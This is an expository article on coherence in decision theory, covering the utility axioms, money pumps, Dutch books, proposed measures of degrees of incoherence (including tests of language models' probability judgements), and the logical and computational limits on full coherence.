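# Degrees of coherence in agents and how to measure them

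## What coherence requires, and how the question of degree arose

In decision theory, an agent is coherent when its preferences fit a single utility function and its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. An agent is anything that has beliefs and chooses between options, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The theory dates mostly from the first half of the twentieth century. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out what coherence means for beliefs, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern did the same for preferences. Under their theorems, an agent is either coherent or incoherent. Yet people also talk about coherence as a matter of degree. An adult seems more coherent than a toddler, and a careful investor more coherent than a compulsive gambler. Whether anyone can make such comparisons exact is a newer and much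 less settled question.

### Preferences and the four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. "A pear for certain" is a lottery, and so is "a pear if this coin lands heads, otherwise a plum". The agent compares lotteries two at a time, and the basic judgement is that one is at least as good as the other. If the agent judges lottery A at least as good as lottery B, but not B at least as good as A, it strictly prefers A. If it judges each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent. EJT's essay *There are no coherence theorems* gives the theory's four conditions (the axioms) formally. In plain words, they are as follows.

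- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent holds at least one of them to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent holds X to be at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it holds X to be at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that strictly prefers X to Y keeps that preference when a chance of the same third thing dilutes both. Someone who prefers a pear to a plum also prefers "pear on heads, apple on tails" to "plum on heads, apple on tails", since the gambles differ only in what happens on heads.
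- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is good enough to beat Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is bad enough to lose to it. No outcome is so wonderful or so terrible that the slightest chance of it swamps everything else.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them. Such a function assigns a number u(x) to each outcome x so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the lottery's outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, as long as its preferences match those the calculation would produce.

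An agent's utilities can be derived from its preferences. For example, an agent might like pears best, then apples, then plums. We can set u(plum) = 0 and u(pear) = 1, then offer the agent a choice between a certain apple and a gamble that gives a pear with probability p and a plum otherwise. We vary p until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, then u(apple) = 0.7. To be coherent, the agent's other choices must agree with this number. For instance, it must prefer the apple to an even chance of a pear or a plum, because that gamble has an expected utility of only 0.5. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer, but once they are set, the agent's preferences determine the other utilities.

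In this theorem, the probabilities are given in advance. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a version in which, as EJT explains, both the agent's probabilities and its utilities are derived from its preferences, so a single set of axioms covers both halves of coherence.

EJT points out that having to pick one of two options doesn't give an agent complete preferences, although this is why completeness looks like the most harmless of the four. An agent can lack a strict preference in two ways, which we can distinguish by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. EJT calls this second kind of case a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete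 preferences because it neither ranks some pairs of options nor judges them equally good. No utility function can represent these preferences, since it would give each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

### A money pump

Philosophers and economists use the money pump to argue that breaking an axiom harms an agent, which the representation theorem itself does not show. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with, minus some money.

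Suppose an agent prefers a pear to an apple, a plum to a pear, and an apple to a plum, and will pay one cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a pear for the apple and a cent, then a plum for the pear and a cent, then an apple for the plum and a cent. The agent accepts each offer, so it ends up with an apple again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can start over. No utility function u fits these preferences, because it would need u(pear) > u(apple), u(plum) > u(pear), and u(apple) > u(plum), which together imply u(apple) > u(apple).

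The example works only on an agent that considers each offer as it comes. Suppose the agent knows that the trader will make these three offers, each only if it accepted the one before, and then leave. It can reason backwards. It would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave it with an apple, three cents down. It would rather keep the pear, one cent down, so it refuses the second swap. The serious versions of the argument therefore have to work against agents that know every trade in advance. According to EJT, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers such a pump for each of the four axioms, although the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

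The pump for completeness is the weak point. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Because of its preferential gap, it has no objection to either trade, yet it ends up a dollar poorer. But its preferences do not require it to make the second trade. EJT proposes that such an agent follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. This policy protects the agent from every pump for completeness. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, the policy also never requires it to act against a preference. EJT concludes that no theorem implies that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk exploitation.

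A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* disputed that conclusion, replying that plenty of theorems bear on whether agents are coherent, whatever one thinks of their assumptions. The commenter also asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system that had incomplete preferences and did not look foolish. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a "coherence theorem". The policy itself is harder to dismiss. An agent with incomplete preferences is incoherent by the definition at the start of this section, but if it follows the policy, it may still be impossible to money-pump. People often treat incoherence and vulnerability to money pumps as the same thing.

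### Probabilities and Dutch books

For beliefs, incoherence and exploitation correspond much more closely. Under the laws of probability, no event has a probability below 0, an event that is certain has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. A bookmaker offers the forecaster two tickets, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the fair prices are 60 cents and 50 cents, so the forecaster buys both for $1.10. Only one ticket will pay out, so the forecaster loses ten cents whatever the weather. If the probabilities had been 0.6 and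 0.3, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from the forecaster for 90 cents and collected a dollar.

A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own stated probabilities but together certain to lose money. De Finetti showed in the 1930s that stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. The rain example illustrates one direction, that incoherent probabilities allow a Dutch book. In the other direction, if the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, every fair bet has an expected gain of zero by those probabilities, and so does any bundle of fair bets. A bundle that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so no such bundle exists.

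The Dutch book argument assumes an agent that will take either side of any bet at its stated price and that values small sums of money consistently. As EJT stresses, Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs, not preferences. A forecaster with coherent probabilities may still prefer pears to apples, plums to pears, and apples to plums.

### Coherence is not accuracy

A dogmatist who is certain of rain gives rain a probability of 1 and no rain a probability of 0. These add up to 1, so no Dutch book can be made against him. If the day stays dry, he was as wrong as possible but still coherent. He would have paid a full dollar for the rain ticket and lost it, but that loss depended on the weather, and a Dutch book must make money whatever the weather. Suppose a colleague gave rain 0.1 and no rain 0.95. She is incoherent because her probabilities add up to 1.05, and a bookmaker can take five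 cents from her whether or not it rains. Yet she was nearly right about the dry day, and her forecast was a better guide to the weather than his.

The dogmatist does fail a slightly stricter standard. Buying the rain ticket for a dollar can lose him money and can never win him any, so declining the bet would be at least as good in every case and better in one. EJT describes the complete class theorem, which covers bets of this sort. By this theorem, if an agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, its policy avoids being outdone in this way if and only if it maximises expected utility under probabilities that are above zero for every possible circumstance. Even this standard is weak, since a dogmatist who lowers his probability to 0.999 meets it while being hardly less wrong.

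The same goes for preferences. A person who would rather count blades of grass than eat or sleep may satisfy all four axioms perfectly.

### Three matters involving time

Coherence also requires an agent's present beliefs to fit with its expected later ones, and an agent can fail this requirement while being coherent at every single moment. Suppose our forecaster has corrected her earlier mistake and now gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.4. She plans to look at a barometer this evening and thinks a high and a low reading equally likely. She will move to 0.8 if the reading is low and to 0.5 if it is high, so her expected later probability is 0.65, although her present one is 0.6. A bookmaker can profit from the difference. He buys a rain ticket from her now for 60 cents and sells it back to her this evening at her new price, which costs her 20 cents after a low reading and earns her 10 cents after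 a high one. He also makes a 15-cent bet with her at even odds, which she regards as fair, that the reading will be high, so she loses five cents overall whatever the barometer shows.

The rule she broke is conditionalisation. When an agent learns a fact, its new probability for rain should equal its old probability that both rain and the fact are true, divided by its old probability for the fact. This rule also has a Dutch book argument. EJT states, in the same form as for the probability laws, that a set of bets with a guaranteed net loss is available if and only if the agent updates by some other rule.

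Whether agents tend to become more coherent over time is a separate, factual question. The forecaster did so when she went from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, which corrected an inconsistency in her opinions without her learning anything about the weather. An argument that agents would gain from becoming more coherent does not settle whether they tend to do so. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, accepts that there is generally an incentive to become more coherent, but adds that the resulting pressure may for all anyone knows be so weak that it often makes no difference.

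### The exchange of 2024

Anyone who speaks of a rise in coherence assumes that coherence comes in degrees. In 2024, two commenters on LessWrong, a forum focused on rationality and AI, encountered this assumption while discussing Oleg Trott's post *Alignment* (2024). Trott had suggested giving a powerful AI the plain-language goal of doing what some chosen person would have wanted after careful thought. A reader observed that this was a one-person version of an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

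In Yudkowsky's summary of the idea in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an extremely advanced AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. A critic in the thread doubted that this process has a coherent result, since the values people reach may depend on the route their reflection takes. A defender held that it would still leave people with better values by their own standards.

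The critic is probably the LessWrong user sunwillrise, because he mentions having posted a question about coherence arguments, and the site's *Coherence Arguments* page lists one by that user. The defender began by telling the critic to hand over all the money in his bank account, since someone without coherent preferences would presumably not mind. The critic answered that he did have preferences, including one for keeping his money, but that they were probably not coherent because a clever enough opponent could money-pump him.

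The defender then realized that the critic was treating coherence as binary, while he treated it "more as a sliding scale". He agreed that full coherence is out of reach. An embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than it, cannot be fully coherent, and the classical standard also requires logical omniscience, meaning certainty of every logical truth and of every logical consequence of what one is certain of. But he wrote that when he notices a Dutch book against himself and changes to avoid such books in future, he has become more coherent "in a meaningful way (but not in a way I could formalize)". On this view, extrapolation is worth doing if it makes a person's values more coherent, even if it doesn't produce a utility function.

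This helped the critic understand his opponent's view but left him confused about the subject itself. He replied that he understood the yes-or-no notion of coherence mathematically, but did not think he understood the scale that way. He also expected them to keep disagreeing about where on the scale extrapolation would take a human being, and was fairly confident that they had no effective way to resolve this.

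The defender's example is persuasive but less simple than it looks. Suppose the forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain also gives 0.55 to rain with wind. She notices the ten-cent Dutch book and fixes it by lowering rain to 0.5, so that her numbers for rain and no rain add up to 1. But she now rates rain with wind as more probable than rain, which is impossible. A bookmaker can sell her the ticket on rain with wind for 55 cents, buy the ticket on rain from her for 50, and be sure of making at least five cents. She has improved if we measure the size of the sure loss, but not if we count the pairs of opinions that clash, because there are still two. Her numbers for "rain with wind" and "no rain", which cannot both happen, still add up to 1.05, and the repair has only replaced the clash between "rain" and "no rain" with one between "rain with wind" and "rain". Numerical measures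 of incoherence exist for both beliefs and choices, and anyone designing one has to decide what to count in a case like hers.

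## The view that coherence is all or nothing

The forecaster who repaired one pair of her opinions and upset another is still open to a Dutch book, so one could conclude that she has made no progress. On this view an agent is either coherent or not, and "more coherent" makes no more sense than "more prime" does for numbers. According to *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015), the standard framework for rational degrees of belief distinguishes only between those that obey the probability laws perfectly and those that don't. A forecaster whose probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.01 is therefore in the same class as one who picks numbers at random. Even so, there are good arguments for not drawing finer distinctions.

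### What the theorems cover

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function represents an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all four axioms. An agent that breaks one axiom once therefore has no utility function, just like an agent that breaks all four at every opportunity, and the theorem does not measure the difference between them.

In *Rejecting Representationalism*, the philosophers Meacham and Weisberg raise a related problem for using such theorems to describe real people. A representation theorem yields probabilities and utilities only for agents whose preferences meet its conditions, so anyone who applies it to real people must add a claim about how far their preferences meet those conditions. It is hard to believe that they always do. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries,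 but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips would save ten dollars. We could suppose that the shopper takes special pleasure in a grocery bargain, but they reply that if we let utility absorb every impulse and habit in this way, the claim that people maximise it becomes trivial.

A more modest claim, called the approximate representation view, is that people's preferences come close to meeting the theorem's conditions, and that some of the theorem's probabilities and utilities come close to people's real ones. A defender of the all-or-nothing view will object to "close", because the theorem supplies no functions at all for an agent that misses its conditions even slightly.

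That is correct, but it doesn't show that there are no degrees of coherence. Pythagoras's theorem is also an equivalence: a triangle with sides a, b and c has a right angle opposite c if and only if a² + b² = c². For a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5.1, the theorem shows only that the angle is not a right angle, since 3² + 4² is 25 and 5.1² is 26.01. Yet the angle is about 92.4 degrees, which most people would call nearly right. The cosine rule gives its size, because it connects the error in the equation to the error in the angle. We need a similar result to measure degrees of coherence.

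Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the “almost implies near” phenomenon*, prove a result of this kind for the independence axiom. Under the exact axiom, an agent that is indifferent between lotteries p and q remains indifferent when the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion. Their relaxed version lets the proportions differ slightly. If one mixture contains a share α of p, there must be some share α′ of q, less than ε away from α, that makes the agent indifferent between the two mixtures. An experimenter could in principle measure ε.

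Chambers and Echenique show that if an agent's preferences satisfy this relaxed axiom and are also complete, transitive and continuous, then two functions exist. One, u, scores lotteries in exactly the order in which the agent ranks them. The other, ℓ, scores them by expected utility. Both run from 0 for the worst lottery to 1 for the best, and they agree on every outcome that is certain. With n possible outcomes, the two scores for any lottery differ by less than n²ε, so the difference approaches zero as ε does. A small difference also limits the harm of treating the agent as coherent. If the two functions never differ by more than δ, an adviser who picks the option with the highest ℓ can fall short of the agent's favourite by at most 2δ on the scale of u, because ℓ can be up to δ too high for the chosen option and up to δ too low for the favourite.

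Their example is a version of the Allais paradox, a violation of independence. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, most respondents preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1, the first preference requires u(3,000) to be above 0.8. The second requires 0.25 × u(3,000) to be below 0.2, so u(3,000) must be below 0.8. No utility function can satisfy both conditions. But using a formula that other researchers had fitted to people's choices, Chambers and Echenique calculate that raising the 25% chance to 27% would reverse the second preference and remove the conflict, so an ε of 0.02 is enough for these four lotteries. Across a wider range of lotteries, the fitted formula and an expected-utility function differ by at most about 0.1.

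The general guarantee is much looser than the example suggests. With ε at 0.02 and three outcomes, it allows a gap of nearly 0.18. With eight outcomes the limit is 1.28, which is no restriction on a scale from 0 to 1. Chambers and Echenique get a tighter limit by relaxing a different axiom, which concerns gambles whose prizes are also gambles. Under that version, and some further mild conditions, the gap for a lottery with k outcomes stays below (k − 1)ε. Both results assume complete and transitive preferences, so they don't apply to the agent that pays to go round in a circle of apples, pears and plums, or to the one that cannot choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. For those agents, "nearly coherent" has to be defined in some other way.

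### Multiplying the stakes

For beliefs, the sure loss from a Dutch book doesn't by itself measure the degree of incoherence, because it depends on the stakes, which the bookmaker chooses. The forecaster who gave 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain lost ten cents on a pair of dollar tickets. With the same opinions, she would have lost $100 on thousand-dollar tickets. Someone whose two numbers add up to 1.01 loses a cent on dollar tickets and ten dollars on thousand-dollar ones, so the bookmaker can make either of them the bigger loser by choosing the tickets.

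If a bookmaker can guarantee that an agent loses money, he can make the loss as large as he likes by raising the stakes. Suppose the agent gives event j a probability of q_j, and the bookmaker sells it s_j tickets that each cost q_j dollars and pay $1 if the event happens. A negative s_j means the bookmaker buys tickets from the agent. The agent gains s_j(1 − q_j) dollars if the event happens and −s_j q_j dollars if it doesn't. Multiplying every s_j by a thousand therefore multiplies the agent's total gain or loss by a thousand, whichever events happen.

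Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, treat Dutch books as "a binary diagnostic" for this reason. They tested the probability judgements of large language models and recorded whether each set of answers broke a law of probability, but not by how much. In separate conversations, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. The first pair adds up to 105% and the second to 123%, but each counts as one violation.

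The scaling argument shows that a sure loss means nothing until someone states the stakes, but it doesn't rule out measuring incoherence after that. On tickets of equal size, the Taiwan answers always lose 4.6 times as much as the election answers, whether the tickets pay a cent or a million dollars. Dividing the loss by the size of the bets removes the effect of the bookmaker's arbitrary choice of stakes, because doubling the stakes doubles both the loss and the divisor. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane divide the loss by the money set aside to cover each bet. Their *Measures of incoherence* (2002) compares several such divisors.

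Filbry and colleagues also need degrees of coherence to report their own results. They used thirty scenarios: ten paired an event with its negation, ten described the same event in two wordings, and ten asked about a series of six thresholds, such as Nvidia's share price falling below $150, $140 and so on. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, more than half the scenarios produced a violation for almost every combination of model and type of test. When they asked within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma-4-31B, a smaller Google model. One Dutch book is enough to make an agent incoherent, so a strict yes-or-no test would class Gemma as incoherent in both conditions. Filbry and colleagues sensibly conclude that modern models able to reason at length before answering "generally satisfy" the basic axioms when all the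 questions come in one conversation.

A violation rate is a crude measure that depends on the agenda, the set of events on which the researchers test coherence. Six thresholds make fifteen pairs, and the whole series fails if even one pair is in the wrong order. A longer series would give a model more chances to fail, even if it judged probabilities in the same way.

For updating, Filbry and colleagues use a continuous scale. They compare a model's new probabilities with those that conditionalisation requires, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each hypothesis, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the correct probability to the model's probability, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the correct probability. The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. In one puzzle about identifying an invented protein, the correct probabilities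 for the two surviving candidates were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to answer at once, a divergence of about 0.32 with natural logarithms. With time to reason, it gave the correct figures to three decimal places. The puzzles supplied the probabilities needed to work out the correct answer. In another test, based on the game Twenty Questions, the researchers instead calculated the required probabilities from the model's own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer, so the score measured whether its updates were consistent with those judgements.

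### How one inconsistency spreads

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has raised the possibility that an agent with one small inconsistency is implicitly inconsistent about everything. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she had defended the idea that coherence arguments push agents towards pursuing goals consistently. Her later argument casts doubt on whether they push agents in any particular direction.

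Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars, whatever she already owns. If she trades a dollar for an apple and then the apple for two dollars, she gains a dollar, though she is indifferent to each trade. If she instead buys the apple for two dollars and sells it for one, she loses a dollar and is again indifferent to each trade. She can reach any sum of money by repeating these rounds, and she can turn money into apples by stopping halfway. Her preferences therefore imply that every combination of apples and dollars is as good as every other. The problem spreads to other goods too. If a loaf of bread is worth two dollars to her, it is worth both one apple and two apples.

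A circle of strict preferences leads to similar trouble. If we follow the chain of preferences, the fruit-swapping agent of the money pump ranks the apple above that same apple. An outsider will tell the agent to reform because it pays money to end up where it began. Grace replies that, from the agent's own point of view, the loss is also equivalent to a series of improvements, since it welcomed every trade. She asks why it should reform because of the lost money and ignore the improvements. If its preferences support any valuation at all, they support becoming less coherent as much as becoming more coherent. A scale of coherence would then measure nothing that mattered to the agent. Grace is tentative about how far this argument goes, and allows that the trouble might sometimes be limited to some of the agent's preferences.

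The derivation uses transitivity to get from "a dollar is as good as an apple" and "an apple is as good as two dollars" to "a dollar is as good as two dollars". The apple buyer may never take that step, because transitivity is the axiom she breaks. If asked directly, she will say that she prefers two dollars to one. She would have to accept the conclusion if she kept both of her prices and also obeyed transitivity. A trader could still lead her through the swaps one at a time, but only if he made the right offers and she never looked ahead.

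Grace herself observes that slightly incoherent people do not seem to be indifferent between everything, just as slightly inconsistent people do not believe everything. The comparison is close because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. A man might remember that the library shuts at five but also believe, because of a concert there this evening, that it does not. From "the library shuts at five" he can infer "the library shuts at five or the moon is made of cheese". His other belief rules out the first half, so it follows that the moon is made of cheese. Nobody reasons like this. The man may never bring the two beliefs together, and if he does, he will probably give one of them up. Either way, the contradiction does not affect his beliefs about the moon.

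Even agents that followed every swap to the end could differ in how incoherent they are. A buyer with prices of $1 and $2 loses a dollar each time a trader takes her round the loop, so the trader needs a hundred rounds to take $100 from her. If her prices were $1 and $1.01, he would need ten thousand. Both buyers are implicitly indifferent between everything, but the first is far easier to exploit. AI Impacts makes a similar comparison between a creature that always values a red ball at twelve blue ones and a creature whose valuations are inconsistent. The two are very similar, but the consistent one wastes slightly less. A company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities, and tries to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its main business the next, wastes much more.

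None of this answers Grace's question about whether an incoherent agent has any reason to prefer the less wasteful end of the scale. But the scale can exist even if the agent has no such reason, just as temperature has degrees whether or not anyone has a reason to want it higher.

### What a claim of degree must include

The all-or-nothing view is right that the classical theorems do not supply a scale. Chambers and Echenique stress that their results would be meaningless without a fixed scale for the two functions, because rescaling them could make the distance arbitrarily small or large. Similarly, the size of a Dutch book is not informative until it is divided by something. Anyone who calls one agent more coherent than another must therefore state the measure, including the agenda and the units.

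The measure doesn't have to produce a number for every agent. We could say, for example, that one forecaster is more coherent than another if every pair of opinions that clashes for the first also clashes for the second, and the second has further clashes. This rule needs no bets, but it leaves many comparisons undecided. It cannot rank the forecaster in the previous section against her earlier self, because her repair removed one clash and created another.

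A stated measure can still mislead if people forget what it measures. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published research on how "incoherence" in AI systems changes with their intelligence and the difficulty of their tasks. A critic complained in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the researchers defined the word technically but then, in the paper and its publicity, slipped between that definition and the ordinary meaning.

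## Why no real agent can be fully coherent

A forecaster whose probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.1 can quickly correct them, and if she assigns probabilities to nothing else, she is then perfectly coherent. Coherence becomes harder as she assigns probabilities to more claims. If those claims include everything that follows from what she already accepts, the laws of probability require her to know more logic and mathematics than any person or machine ever will.

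### Certainty of every theorem

Suppose A implies B, meaning B is true whenever A is. We can split B into two events that cannot both happen: A itself, and B without A. By the addition law, P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A). No probability is below 0, so P(B) must be at least as large as P(A). For example, rain cannot be less probable than rain with wind.

Let A be something the agent is certain of, such as the basic rules of arithmetic. Then P(A) = 1, so anything that follows from A must also have a probability of 1, however long the proof is and whether or not anyone has found it. A truth of pure logic follows from any statement, so it must have a probability of 1 too. Coherence therefore requires logical omniscience.

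In the 1640s the mathematician Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was a prime number. Leonhard Euler discovered in 1732 that it is 641 times 6,700,417. Fermat accepted the ordinary rules of arithmetic, and this product follows from them, so under the probability laws he should have been certain that the number was not prime. He was therefore incoherent, although nobody at the time could have pointed out his mistake.

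Leonard Savage, whose theorem derives probabilities from preferences, worried about this consequence of his theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). In his example, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to calculate the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the bet could win.

Suppose a bookmaker sells ten-cent tickets on the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the winning ticket pays a dollar. A buyer who has no idea what the digit is gives each possibility a probability of 0.1. Her probabilities add up to 1, but the digit follows from the definition of pi, so full coherence requires a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. Her preferences are also incoherent, since she would pay nine cents for any of the nine tickets that cannot win. Calculating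 the digit would let her buy the winning ticket and make 90 cents, but she would be foolish to try if the computing cost a thousand dollars.

Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. One difficulty is that working out how much thought to give a bet also takes thought.

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a remedy in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone can know one fact, and know that it implies another, yet not know the second because he has never drawn the inference. For Hacking, drawing it is a way of learning, like looking out of the window, and can change a person's probabilities. The ticket buyer's ten equal probabilities are therefore acceptable until she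 calculates the digit.

The problem with this remedy is that it sets the lowest standard for the agents that know least. A forecaster who gave rain with wind a higher probability than rain would count as coherent as long as she never noticed that a day with rain and wind is a day with rain. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, keeps the stricter standard, which requires logical omniscience. He accepts that our ordinary judgements about who is rational seem to conflict with this requirement, but argues that they are consistent with it and even give us a reason to accept it.

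### Checking can take too long

Many simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" are enough to put coherence out of reach, even without mathematics as hard as the digits of pi. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) starts from an example by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in which the problem is to decide whether "if A then B" can have a probability of 0.6 when A has a probability of 0.8 and B has a probability of 0.3.

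Either A and B are both true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. In this logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is not, so that case must have a probability of 0.4. The two cases in which A is true must add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.4 for both being true. The two cases in which B is true must add up to 0.3, so "only B" would need a probability of −0.1. Probabilities can't be negative, so no assignment of probabilities to the four cases meets all these requirements.

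The same method works for any number of statements, but each new basic proposition doubles the number of cases. Thirty propositions give more than a billion cases, and three hundred give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if an agent's probabilities for m statements are coherent, some probability distribution over at most m + 1 cases produces them all. For a hundred statements, anyone given the right 101 cases and their probabilities can quickly confirm coherence without going through the whole list of cases. It is hard to find those cases or establish that there are none.

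Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which we can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick way to solve it would give us a quick way to solve every other problem in the class. Nobody has found a quick way to solve any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

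Part of the proof is immediate. If all the stated probabilities are 1, they are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together, and deciding that was already known to be NP-complete. More surprisingly, the problem stays NP-complete when each statement mentions at most two basic propositions. Checking whether statements that short can all be true together is easy, so the difficulty in this case comes from the probabilities.

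The proof of this part turns a graph-colouring problem into a question about coherence. Exam timetabling is a familiar form of this problem. Suppose a school has three exam slots, in the morning, afternoon and evening, and some pairs of exams share a student. A teacher who hasn't seen the timetable gives each exam a probability of one third of being in each slot. She is certain that no exam is in two slots, and that no two exams that share a student are in the same slot.

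Her numbers are coherent if and only if a timetable without clashes exists. If they are coherent, some case has a probability above zero. Every exam in such a case has exactly one slot, because its three possibilities exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1. There are also no clashes, so the case is a working timetable. Conversely, if a working timetable exists, the teacher can make two more by moving every morning exam to the afternoon, every afternoon exam to the evening and every evening exam to the morning, and then doing the same again. Giving each of the three timetables a probability of one third produces her original numbers. To know whether her numbers are coherent, she would therefore have to know whether the timetabling problem has a solution, and with several hundred exams no computer may be able to work that out.

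NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many others are easy. Suppose each statement mentions at most two propositions, and we draw a line between any two propositions that occur in the same statement. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that we can check coherence quickly if the lines never form a loop.

Choosing coherent probabilities is also easier than checking whether someone else's are coherent. An agent could write down ten scenarios, each of which makes every basic proposition either true or false, and give them weights that add up to 1. The probability of any statement is then the total weight of the scenarios in which it is true. These probabilities are coherent for every statement built from those propositions, and the calculation is short. The teacher cannot use this method because her scenarios have to fit facts about the exams that she already accepts.

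### No program can cover all of arithmetic

Choosing scenarios fails for arithmetic, where a complete scenario would have to settle infinitely many sentences about numbers. Even a computer with unlimited time and memory could not give coherent probabilities to all these sentences while treating the Peano axioms, a standard set of assumptions about the whole numbers, as certain.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein et al., 2016) defines coherence for this setting by two main conditions. Every theorem must have probability 1, and if the axioms prove that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. No program can meet both conditions, though each is easy to meet alone. A program that gives every sentence probability 1 meets the first, and a program that gives every sentence probability 0 meets the second.

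To see why, suppose such a program could calculate any probability as precisely as we liked. We list all the sentences of arithmetic in some order, then go down the list, accepting either the sentence or its negation each time. Let T be the conjunction of everything we have accepted so far, and suppose that T has a probability above zero. If the next sentence is S, the probabilities of "T and S" and "T and not S" add up to the probability of T, so at least one of them is above zero. We calculate both with more and more precision until one is clearly above zero, then accept S if it is "T and S", or the negation of S if it is "T and not S". This always takes a finite time, and we can then move on to the next sentence.

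For every sentence, this procedure accepts either the sentence or its negation. The accepted sentences are consistent with the Peano axioms. Any contradiction would involve only finitely many of them, and their conjunction would have probability 0, but the procedure never accepts a sentence that brings the probability to 0. The accepted sentences therefore form a complete consistent extension of the axioms. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 strengthening of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can generate such an extension, so the program we started with cannot exist.

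Some versions of coherence are even further out of reach. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of probabilities for science to have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and to serve as a design for a "learning machine". In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that these aims conflict badly. They examine a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, in which every truth of arithmetic has a probability of 1, whether or not anyone can prove it. The framework also requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it.

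Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows how much this rule requires. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. For any n, a finite calculation settles whether there is an exception among the first n numbers, so an agent that satisfies the framework gives that statement a probability of 0 or 1. The limit of these probabilities is therefore 0 or 1, so the agent must be certain of the truth about Goldbach's conjecture, even if the Peano axioms neither prove nor refute it.

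Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula in the language of arithmetic can define such probabilities. A sentence of pure arithmetic would have probability 1 exactly when it is true, and Alfred Tarski had proved that no such formula can define the set of true sentences. This is a stronger limit than uncomputability. No program can decide in general which programs eventually stop, but a formula can still define the set of programs that do.

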